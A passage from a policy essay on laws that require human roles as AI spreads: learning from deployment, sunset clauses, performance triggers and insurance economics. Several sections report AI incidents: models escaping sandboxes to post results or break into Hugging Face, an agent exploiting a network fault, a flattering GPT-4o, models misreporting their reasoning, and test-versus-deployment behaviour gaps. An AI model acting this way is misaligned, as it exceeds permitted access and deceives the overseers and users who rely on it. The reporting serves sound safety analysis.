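Keeping a person in each role is an indirect way to prevent this. A law firm that must have a lawyer approve every document can still buy all its drafts from the same supplier, and the supplier can still raise its prices. A mandate helps mainly if the lawyers could do the work themselves when the firm cancels its contract. For that they need practice drafting unaided, which review alone doesn't provide. Le Quesne and colleagues describe more direct remedies, including closer scrutiny of mergers and rules that stop a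 dominant supplier from discriminating between customers.

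## Does restricting deployment slow learning about safety?

Some faults in an AI system appear only once people use it, so a law that restricts its use can delay the discovery of those faults. Critics of mandates argue that a rule meant to protect people could therefore leave a system less safe than it would have become with more use.

OpenAI had such an experience with a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a task in which the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark it was working on called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox meant to block outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped when the sandbox blocked them, and OpenAI's tests had not caught the new behavior.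 The company paused access, built new tests from this and similar incidents, added a monitor that follows the model's whole course of action, and then let staff use the model again.

This supports the case for learning from use, but only OpenAI's staff were using the model. The company didn't have to release it to the public to find the fault.

### What use can teach and what tests can

Wide use is the best way to find rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 3,000 cases has about a 3% chance of revealing it, while 10 million uses a year would produce it about 100 times. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's cars driving past buses that had stopped for children. But discovering a fault in use doesn't guarantee a quick repair. School officials reported further violations after a software update, and Waymo recalled the software in December 2025.

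Developers also learn from deployment how people and a system affect each other. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after good results in its own tests and in a trial with a small share of users. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. But some of the company's expert testers had said before the release that the model seemed slightly off, so OpenAI could have learned part of this earlier by listening to them.

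A program's accuracy can also drift after approval as a hospital's patients or scanners change, and tests done before launch can't measure that drift.

Tests are better for studying dangers that nobody should wait to encounter by accident. A company can simulate a child running into the road a thousand times, changing one detail each time. Tests can also draw on the use of earlier systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes a method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to real conversations that people had with older models. Restricting a new system therefore slows learning less if a similar one is already in wide use.

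Safety tests can misrepresent how a model behaves in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A regulator who relied on such tests alone might hold back a system that behaves acceptably in practice. Another model could just as well behave better in tests than in use.

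### Learning with a person in place

Unlike a ban on use, a requirement for a human role often still lets people learn about safety from deployment. The system runs on real cases, and the person's corrections show where it went wrong. In the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, for example, the state received a record of each disagreement between the AI and the reviewing doctors.

A human reviewer can speed up learning about safety. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 60 of the errors, while without one the company learns only of the five that people complain about. But if the cost of review made the company cut the program back to 500 decisions a month, there would be only five errors and the reviewer would catch three, fewer than complaints alone would reveal at the original volume.

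Goodman and Morgan (2026) write in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that if a medical AI works alone and passes only difficult cases to a doctor, the doctor depends on the AI to identify them. They compare the doctor to a school principal who doesn't know about a problem until a student appears at the office.

Supervised operation still leaves gaps in the evidence. Errors that the reviewer misses go into the record as correct answers. If a doctor blocks a renewal, nobody finds out whether it would have harmed the patient. Patients may also describe their symptoms more or less carefully when they know no doctor will read the answers. To learn how a system performs alone, a state eventually has to let it work alone somewhere, as Utah's later phases would.

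### Does the information come from time or from use?

Economists have built models that support both sides. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), firms in many sectors can adopt a technology that is more productive but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back, so the damage continues. Society learns over time how likely a disaster is. The best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and faster as evidence of safety builds up.

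Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Unregulated firms that don't bear all of the damage will adopt too fast.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how society learns. In Acemoglu and Lensman's basic model, information arrives over time, even if few firms adopt the technology. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Gans assumes that information comes from adoption itself. Delay then postpones both the benefits and the discovery of harms, so faster adoption is generally better, especially if people can reverse it. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial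 intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

A hypothetical medical program shows how much depends on this assumption. The program has a 70% chance of working. Universal use would prevent 10 deaths a year if the program works and cause 30 a year if it doesn't. Regulators are planning for ten years and might learn whether it works by the end of the first year. If they find out, either everyone uses it from then on or they withdraw it, depending on the result.

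In one version of the example, withdrawing the program ends the harm. In the other, the harm continues after withdrawal because clinics that adopted the program closed the service it replaced and can't reopen it. The table gives the expected number of lives saved over the ten years.

| Who uses it in year one | Time reveals the truth, harm stops | Time reveals the truth, harm lasts | Only use reveals the truth, harm stops | Only use reveals the truth, harm lasts |
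|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 63 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| One person in twenty | 62.9 | 58.9 | 62.9 | 58.9 |
| Everyone | 61 | −20 | 61 | −20 |

Waiting a year is the best choice if regulators can learn whether the program is safe just by waiting. If they can learn this only from its use, they learn nothing while they wait, and the zeros are based on the assumption that they wait indefinitely. The number of people who should try the program then depends on whether harm lasts. Releasing it to everyone works nearly as well as a small trial if the harm stops, but is worse than never using the program if the harm lasts.

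The small trial is the best choice or close to it in every column, and both sides could accept it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's gradual path also starts small. However, the example assumes that a trial with one person in twenty reveals as much as deployment to everyone, which isn't true of very rare faults.

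A more recent model, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), includes learning both from waiting and from using a technology, and treats learning from use as risky because a technology can be hard to reverse. Both kinds of learning apply to AI. Researchers improve their tests every year whether or not a particular hospital adopts a program, but they can't observe how the program affects that hospital's patients until the hospital adopts it.

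Regulators also learn little from faster adoption if companies keep their findings to themselves. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out that a developer who wants to continue has little reason to report its doubts truthfully. They look for rules that work well however the developer learns, and arrive at something like a regulatory sandbox, a legal space for supervised trials. The developer can proceed without penalty up to a firm limit. Within that limit, it has a strong incentive to stop if it discovers serious harm to its own prospects, and the limit protects everyone else if the developer is too optimistic.

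### What monitoring has caught

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues for monitoring medical AI after it goes on sale. The American think tank says the FDA designed its reviews for physical devices and predictable software. Some AI devices can give different outputs for the same input, or keep learning after approval, so a review before sale can't establish how they will behave. The FDA itself accepted in draft guidance in January 2025 that testing before sale may not completely control the risks.

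The institute proposes two kinds of check for devices that are both unpredictable and potentially harmful:

- For devices that keep learning, the manufacturer and hospital would periodically repeat the original tests. The interval would grow if the results stayed stable.
- For devices whose design makes their outputs vary, hospitals would collect errors and poor outcomes in a shared registry. A comparison between hospitals could show whether the trouble comes from the device or from how one hospital uses it.

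Repeating the original tests is cheap because the correct answers already exist, but it detects only changes in the program itself. If a hospital buys a new scanner whose images the program misreads, the program will still pass the tests, which use old images. The institute allows hospitals to add their own data, which would catch this problem but cost more.

The model for the registry is Sentinel, a network the FDA launched in 2008 to search insurance claims and medical records for harm from approved products. Paragon Health Institute credits Sentinel with detecting warning signs about opioids, bleeding from anticoagulants, and heart failure from some diabetes drugs, but says it has also had failures.

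Such a system can also correct false alarms that come from relying on incident reports alone. After doctors reported many cases of bleeding among patients taking dabigatran, a new anticoagulant, the FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare bleeding rates for dabigatran and warfarin, an older anticoagulant. The rate for dabigatran was no higher.

AI devices have no equivalent of Sentinel. The FDA can order a study of a device after approval only in some circumstances, and it encourages monitoring plans more often than it requires them. Epic's sepsis program, for example, was widely used without monitoring. Its use produced plenty of data, but people learned little from it until outside researchers compared the program's warnings with what happened to patients.

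Paragon Health Institute wants participation to be voluntary and expects fear of lawsuits to persuade manufacturers and hospitals to join. The same fear could lead a company with bad results to stay out. Goodman and Morgan warn that independent researchers will depend on companies' willingness to share data, much of which is held outside hospitals. A state could let a medical AI work without a doctor on the condition that its errors are published.

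### Internal use at the frontier laboratories

In autumn 2026, the companies that build the most capable models made their own version of this argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divided a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and its behavior in staff members' real work helps OpenAI decide whether to release it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account.

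Six days later, Mills's Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, and that many no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that it was already using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily inside the company, and it had no plan to release it.

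Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports this. During an internal security test, OpenAI's models got past their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had never planned to release the main model involved.

These companies can still learn a lot without releasing a model. On September 20, one of OpenAI's training agents exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. Outside organizations can take part too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four, including the evaluator METR, that will examine its models and safeguards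 from inside the company.

Internal use of a model is a poorer guide than public release to how the public will behave. A company's few thousand employees include few scammers and know more about AI than most customers do. A company that never releases a model may never learn how lonely teenagers respond to it, but it also doesn't expose them to the model.

This debate is about releasing models rather than requiring human roles, since a released model could work with or without a person's approval. It does show that there are options between releasing a model fully and learning nothing about its safety.

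### When the argument holds

Restricting use is most likely to slow progress on safety when failures are small, visible, attributable and reversible. Waymo's school bus problem nearly met these conditions. Cameras recorded the violations, the cars' software was clearly responsible, and an update could reach the whole fleet. But the failures were small partly by luck, because a child could have stepped out in front of one of the cars.

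Frontier models may not meet the conditions for learning about safety through deployment. A serious cyberattack could do too much damage to be an acceptable way to learn, and a failure might go unnoticed. Mills quotes a researcher who expects that models smarter than people will be able to trick people, and reports that some internal models have given misleading accounts of their reasoning.

Ordinary harm can also be hard to attribute. Suppose a program raises its users' risk of a heart attack from 2% to 2.1%. It causes one extra heart attack per 1,000 users, but that heart attack looks like any other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need to compare about 315,000 users with as many similar people who don't use the program. Widespread use provides enough users, but if everyone has adopted the program, researchers have nobody to compare them with.

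The argument that restricting deployment slows learning about safety is weakest when the harm is a gradual loss of human influence. A ministry that automated one department a year might never have an incident to report. By the time the harm appeared, the ministry would have lost the people who knew how to do the work, so the change would be hard to reverse.

Gans could reply that nobody will understand this risk without trying automation somewhere. Researchers could learn about part of this risk from a limited trial. If one county replaced its caseworkers with software, they could compare its decisions with a neighboring county's and test every year whether its remaining staff could still take over. But the trial wouldn't show how a government behaves when it no longer needs any of its officials, because the state around the county would still depend on thousands of them.

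## Why mandates outlast their reasons, and how expiry rules could help

A trial can show that software no longer needs a human reviewer, but a law requiring one stays in force until a legislature repeals it. Repeal is hard when the people in the role would each lose a great deal and everyone else would gain only a little. It also gets harder with time, because people build careers on the role or pay to enter it.

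### The price of a protected role

The economist Gordon Tullock described this problem in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). New York's taxi medallions are a good example. The city required a medallion for every yellow cab and limited the number of medallions, and the price of one eventually reached $1.2 million, according to The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*.

If a medallion added $60,000 a year to its owner's profit and buyers wanted a 5% return, they would pay up to $1.2 million for it. The seller would keep the whole gain from the limit, and the buyer would earn only an ordinary return. If the city then lifted the limit, the buyer would lose the $1.2 million. The economist John Kay concludes that the harm from restrictive licenses is usually irreversible.

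In New York, medallion owners lost their protection from competition without any repeal when Uber began carrying passengers in cars that had no medallion. Medallion prices crashed, and many owners still had loans to repay. *Distressed Drivers*, an article from Columbia's law school, recounts how courts rejected the owners' claims for compensation.

People spend years training to be train conductors or radiologists and take out mortgages based on the salary, even though they can't sell the job. So those who lose most from repeal may have gained little from the mandate. Compensation can help. If dropping a role saves an employer $100,000 a year, and the worker would earn $40,000 a year less elsewhere for ten years, four years of savings would cover the $400,000 loss. But generous buyouts give other occupations a reason to seek protection.

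### Two people on a freight train

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives, while the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions killed 47 people.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019. The agency's head at the time cited a railroad-commissioned study that found no concrete evidence that two-person crews were safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. The agency later revived the idea and issued *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024).

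Smaller railroads can keep one-person operations that were at least two years old, or start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, if they notify the agency and follow certain safety rules. The largest railroads need approval, and so does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with a one-person crew. To get it, they must show that the change would be "as safe or safer" than using two people.

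The railroads sued and lost by two votes to one in August 2026, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The majority accepted four safety grounds:

- Some trains are now nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40% from 2013 to 2022.
- Research on how crews work raised concerns about losing a second person who can notice mistakes.
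- Positive Train Control, a system that can stop a train automatically, still has outages and doesn't do all of a conductor's safety work.
- Railroad workers described close calls. One engineer said a conductor had saved a child on the track by running onto the nose of the locomotive after the horn and bell failed.

These are reasons to expect a second person to help, but they don't show how much. Judge Elizabeth Branch objected in dissent that the agency hadn't linked the rise in accidents to crew size, or identified a single accident caused by having one person instead of two. In 2019 the agency itself had called the connection between crew size and the Quebec disaster "tangential at best."

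Branch also objected to the agency's estimate that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. That amount would pay for fewer than ten conductors over the same period, at an assumed $100,000 a year each. The estimate leaves out the wages that railroads could save with smaller crews, although the agency had included such costs in 2016. The majority replied that the railroads had provided no usable estimate of their own, and that the approval process still let them seek those savings.

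Rinehart notes that European countries have moved to one-person crews. This shows that one person can run a freight train, but not necessarily a three-mile one. The EU's standard train length on its main freight routes is 740 meters, less than half a mile.

The dispute is hard to settle because the largest American railroads all use at least two people on their main lines, so they have no record of one-person crews there. The test for approval also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Suppose two-person crews have one human-caused accident per million train miles, and one-person crews are equally safe. A railroad would need to run one-person crews for roughly 660 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that their accident rate is at most 10% higher. The agency accepts a risk assessment instead, which makes approval possible but leaves it to officials'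 judgment. The railroads called the test "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice," but the court found that they hadn't supported this claim.

A small railroad, First Coast Railroad, has since asked to use one-person crews, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026). A group of 39 unions opposed the request in the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO's *FRA Should Reject First Coast Railroad’s Petition for One Person Train Crew* (2026).

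The rule has also gained political support. The first Trump administration withdrew the 2016 proposal, but the second defended the 2024 rule in court, and the engineers' union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, gave the administration "full credit" for the victory. Courts are unlikely to remove such a mandate just because the evidence for it is thin, since they decide whether the agency acted reasonably rather than whether two people are safer than one.

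### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so the rule's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. A credible expiry date also weakens Tullock's trap. If everyone had known that New York's medallions would expire in ten years, a medallion earning the same $60,000 a year would have been worth about $463,000 instead of $1.2 million. Its price would have fallen steadily to zero, so no owner would have faced a sudden loss.

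Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that statutes that expire unless reauthorized make up a significant part of Congress's work. Many are renewed. For example, Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002 as a three-year program, then renewed it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. But it let a ten-year ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. Even a high renewal rate would be hard to interpret, because lawmakers may renew a rule either after finding that it works or without examining it.

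American states have tried sunset reviews on a large scale since Colorado adopted them in 1976. Most of these laws set an end date for agencies rather than individual rules. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes a mixed record in which early reviews eliminated some low-value agencies, but the surviving agencies learned how to pass the reviews, which became routine, and several states repealed or softened their laws.

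The same analysis associates sunset laws with a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That is too large to take at face value, because a state growing at 2% a year would have to grow at about 4.5% instead, solely from reviewing its agencies. Excluding poorly matched states shrinks the estimate, and in some groups of states the effect is negative. The analysis's advice to require a real vote for renewal, and to collect evidence on results before that vote, is more convincing than its estimate.

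Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, doubts that expiry dates deliver the benefits their supporters promise, such as better information for lawmakers, and argues that they harm the political process. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* finds that legislatures also use sunset reviews to bargain with the executive branch over what agencies do.

Some AI laws already have expiry or review dates. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 was due to expire in May 2025, but the legislature extended it to July 2027. Utah's waivers for AI pilots are also temporary, and Texas lets companies test AI in a regulatory sandbox for up to 36 months. But in these programs, the exemption expires and the mandate applies again. If Utah's officials did nothing, Doctronic would lose its permission to renew prescriptions with AI, even if the program had worked well.

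The EU's AI Act has a review clause instead of an expiry date. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. But if it leaves the list alone, the human oversight required by Article 14 would continue by default.

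### A trigger for removing a reviewer

A performance trigger loosens or tightens a rule when a measured result crosses a stated threshold. Unlike an expiry date, it depends on what the system can do. Suppose a program looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, and the law requires a doctor to approve every result. A complete trigger could work like this:

- Measure: the share of wrong results among photographs drawn at random from the clinics' real patients.
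- Human benchmark: doctors who review the program's results under normal working conditions. They get 5% wrong.
- Margin: the program working alone must get fewer than 4% wrong.
- Confidence: 95%, meaning that a program with a true error rate of 4% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.
- Tester: a public laboratory independent of the program's maker, the clinics and the doctors. Three specialists settle the right answer for each photograph without seeing the program's or the doctor's.
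- Restoration: after the doctors' approval is no longer required, the laboratory checks 200 random results a month. If 13 or more are wrong, the requirement returns until the program passes a new test.

The benchmark is doctors working with the program because that is what the mandate requires.

A short trial isn't enough. If the program got 3 photographs wrong out of 100, its true error rate could still be more than 7%. The sample needed depends on how far below the threshold the program really is:

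| Program's true error rate | Photographs needed for about an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 500 |
| 3% | 2,200 |
| 3.5% | 9,100 |

With 2,200 photographs, the program passes if it gets at most 72 wrong. The doctors can be tested on the same photographs, and their true error rate would probably be between 4.1% and 5.9%. A program no better than the doctors would almost never pass.

The monthly check catches large changes faster than small ones. A program whose error rate stays at 3% would set off a false alarm about once in ten years. If a new camera pushed the rate to 8%, the check would have about an 80% chance of catching the change in the first month. If the rate rose only to 5%, the check would typically take about five months to catch it.

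Bringing the doctors back works only if they can still read photographs unaided, so the law would also have to fund some of them to keep doing it.

### Pilots and licensed software

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, assessed a role in a similar way, though without a numerical trigger, when aircraft makers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA required this to be at least as safe as having two pilots awake and on duty, and concluded that, with current cockpits, that level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated."

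The research behind that decision broke the second pilot's job into functions that a replacement would have to perform. A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is incapacitated, according to Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Sensors for eye movements or heart rate aren't yet as reliable as a colleague. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

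Rutten and colleagues couldn't judge some of the proposed safeguards because the manufacturers hadn't provided details. A company that wants a human role removed should have to give the tester access to the system that would replace it. EASA's next step is to have new technology tested on normal flights with two pilots, which will produce evidence without removing either pilot.

In *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, Trang (2025) summarizes a proposal by four health policy experts to license medical AI in stages, much as states license doctors. An authority would define what the AI may do, set minimum scores, and require a period of supervised practice in an accredited clinic. Afterwards, the authority could retest the AI regularly and send complaints to a discipline board.

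Software could then qualify for a license, but unlike a doctor, it can change overnight, so an update could make an earlier test result obsolete. Suspending a widely used program could also close clinics across a state, whereas suspending one doctor affects that doctor's patients.

The supervised period would also have to cover more cases than Utah's minimum of 250 renewals, which would be too few for a test like the 4% trigger. To pass on 250 cases, a program could make at most four errors, and one with a true error rate of 3% would pass only about one time in eight.

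### Gaming, gaps and lobbying

Companies can train a system for the test instead of the job. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Drawing cases from real work makes this harder, but companies can also manipulate the human benchmark. A clinic that wants to replace its doctors could rush them before the laboratory measures their work. If their error rate rose from 5% to 7%, a threshold set one point lower would rise from 4% to 6%. A medical association could lower the threshold by sending only its best members. The laboratory should therefore choose the doctors at random and set their working conditions itself.

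A trigger also depends only on what it measures. A trial of 2,200 photographs could miss rare but disastrous errors, and patients may want someone to explain a result. Lawmakers could add conditions for both, but each one makes a good program more likely to fail by chance. A program with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only about a third of the time.

Expiry dates have a different weakness. They give professions and AI companies a fixed date to lobby around, and the public may not notice the renewal vote. A role that might disappear in five years will also attract fewer recruits, which could weaken it before anyone has decided to end it. One compromise is to let the mandate expire only if the laboratory has published its results by then. Lawmakers would have evidence, but supporters of the mandate could try to prevent its expiry by cutting the laboratory's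 funding.

### A trigger for influence

Accuracy is the wrong test for deciding when to end a requirement for a human role that exists to preserve people's influence. Under that test, the requirement would end as machines improve, which is when its defenders think people need it most.

A trigger for influence could instead depend on how much an institution has already delegated. In the imaginary ministry with twenty departments, a law could let officials automate the first ten once there is evidence that AI does the work accurately, but require a legislative vote for each one after that. This would make lawmakers consider the total, though any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

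The ministry could also hold an annual drill. An outside body would switch off the software in a randomly chosen department for a week and count how many urgent cases the staff decide without it. If the staff decided fewer than, say, 70% of them, the ministry would have to hire and train more people before automating anything else.

A drill measures whether people could take over, not whether a government still has to listen to them. Staff might pass the drill every year yet never dare to refuse an order. Counting refusals wouldn't resolve this, because a low number could mean that staff are afraid or that nobody has asked them to do anything wrong.

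It is hard to think of a measurement that could safely trigger the automatic removal of human soldiers, police officers and judges. A sunset clause would also fit poorly, because these roles would disappear if lawmakers did nothing. Sweden changes its constitution by passing the same amendment twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule for removing these roles would make repeal possible but slow, and would give voters a say while the government still depended on people to carry out its orders.

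## Are mandates worth their cost as insurance?

A rule that keeps people in charge of courts or armies has a cost every year, even if AI would have done those jobs without trouble. Homeowners make a similar trade when they buy fire insurance for a house that will probably never burn. Whether a mandate is worth its cost depends on how likely AI is to cause harm in these roles, how bad the harm would be, whether people could undo it, and how much of it the mandate would prevent.

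### Option value and insurance

Defenders of caution often use the word "insurance" for two different arguments, only one of which depends on learning.

The argument for mandates as insurance is based on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, considered land that an owner could develop or leave wild. Once the owner builds, the wilderness is gone, but an owner who waits can find out what the wild land is worth before deciding. Waiting is therefore worth more than a calculation based on today's best guess would suggest.

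Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the mathematics. If W is the uncertain future value of the wild land, D is the future value of developing it, and E means the average over all possibilities, then

$$\text{option value} = E[\max(W, D)] - \max(E[W], E[D])$$

The first term is what owners get on average if they learn the values before choosing, and the second is what they get if they choose now using averages. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on owners disliking risk. It is positive only if they learn something by waiting and can still act on it.

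Estimates of option value vary. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a small survey about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three quarters of what people would pay for the cleanup.

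Insurance here means paying to reduce a possible loss, whether or not anyone learns more about the risk. A sprinkler system, for example, can be worth having even if the owner never finds out how likely a fire was. A permanent mandate works the same way, but one with an expiry date is closer to an option, because lawmakers plan to use what they learn before it expires.

### A two-period example

Suppose a country can delegate a set of tasks to AI now or wait one period. Delegating now gains b in the first period. With probability p, delegation proves harmful and causes a loss L that nobody can undo. If the country waits, it finds out whether delegation is harmful and goes ahead only if it's safe. Waiting gives up b and avoids an expected loss of pL, so it is the better choice if

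$$pL > b$$

If b is 1% of a year's income and L is 20%, waiting wins whenever p is above 5%.

That result depends heavily on whether a country learns by waiting. Suppose safe delegation would also gain 4% of income in the second period. A country that learns by waiting loses only the first 1%, because it collects the 4% later if delegation is safe. Without learning, it can avoid the harm only by never delegating, which also gives up the 4% and raises the break-even probability from 5% to about 21%.

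If p is 10%, delegating now is worth 2.6% of income on average, waiting to learn is worth 3.6%, and never delegating is worth nothing. Someone who believes those numbers should support a temporary mandate and oppose a permanent one.

The gain and the loss also have to cover the right number of years. Ignoring discounting, losing 1% of income every year for 20 years adds up to an L of 20% of one year's income. If the harm made people 20% worse off in each of those years, L would be 400%, and a one-year wait costing 1% of a year's income would break even at a p of 0.25%. If learning the answer took ten years, the wait would cost 10% of a year's income and the break-even p would be 2.5%.

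### Partial protection and partial recovery

Few mandates would remove the whole risk, and people could reverse some of the harm. Let e be the share of the risk that the mandate removes and q the chance of reversing the harm later. The mandate is worth its cost if

$$e(1-q)\,pL > b$$

The table gives the break-even p when b is 1% and L is 20%. "Never" means the mandate would cost too much even if harm were certain.

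| Share of risk removed (e) | No chance of reversal | 50% chance of reversal | 80% chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | Never |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | Never |

The break-even p rises in proportion to the cost of the mandates. If mandates blocked a tenth of AI's gains, Acemoglu's forecast implies a loss of about 0.07% of output after ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's implies about 0.7%. With e and q both at 50%, the break-even p is 1.4% for one year at the lower cost and 14% for one year at the higher cost.

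The chance of reversal, q, depends partly on whether people still know how to do the work. In the skill model by Park and colleagues, people who have to do a fifth of their tasks without AI keep nearly twice as much skill as people with no such rule. If the AI then disappeared, their equation implies that people without the rule would take about twice as long as the practiced group to get back to half of full skill, and people starting from zero would take almost six times as long. The slow recovery from zero follows from an assumption that people with no skill learn very slowly, though good teachers might be able to speed up their learning.

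Practice can therefore substitute for a mandate on decisions. Raising q from 50% to 75% halves the expected permanent loss, as would a mandate that removed half the risk.

### How much growth to give up for safety

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He used a model to calculate the largest risk worth taking for that growth.

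The answer depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling. Jones assumes that a year of life in America is worth six times a year's consumption. If current consumption is 1 and γ is 2, well-being at consumption c is then

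$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c}$$

Well-being is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 7 if consumption becomes infinite. Even unlimited wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth, whereas extinction would eliminate it. Growth without AI would deliver part of that gain anyway, which further lowers the acceptable risk of extinction.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
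|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones finds the results for a γ of 1 or less unappealing, since they would justify any extinction risk below 100% in exchange for infinite consumption.

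In a simpler version, the danger continues for as long as the AI runs. At a 1% risk of extinction per year and a γ of 1, the best policy is to run it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With a γ of 2, the best policy is to stop after 4.5 years. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best policy for either γ is never to start, and nobody knows the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

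These percentages don't carry over to mandates, because extinction isn't the main harm that defenders of human roles fear, and people who lost their influence might still live comfortably. But the reasoning about benefits still applies. If a mandate mostly deprives rich countries of some extra consumption, it reduces well-being less than the lost GDP suggests. If it delays treatments that save lives, the loss is much larger. Jones also notes that poor people gain more from extra consumption and so would accept more risk to get it. A mandate that a wealthy country can easily afford may therefore not be worthwhile for a poor one.

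### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes AI's development as given and estimates how much protection is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. The main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, at most half of which spending could eliminate. Under those assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, the best level averaged 8.1%.

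These figures exclude the value of future generations. *Longtermism's Limited Role* (Shulman and Thornley) likewise argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

Jones's figure of 8% of GDP depends on how effectively spending reduces risk, so it should not be treated as a budget for human-role mandates. The main example assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If it would remove only a fifth, the best level of spending falls to 7.2% of GDP a year, and if it would remove a tenth, the best level is zero. A third of the simulations also gave zero. Mandates would have to compete for the money with safety research and monitoring, which might remove more risk per dollar.

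In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker may need to break only one link, such as the financial system. If so, a temporary mandate costs least in the early years, when b is small and p may already be substantial.

### People who die during the wait

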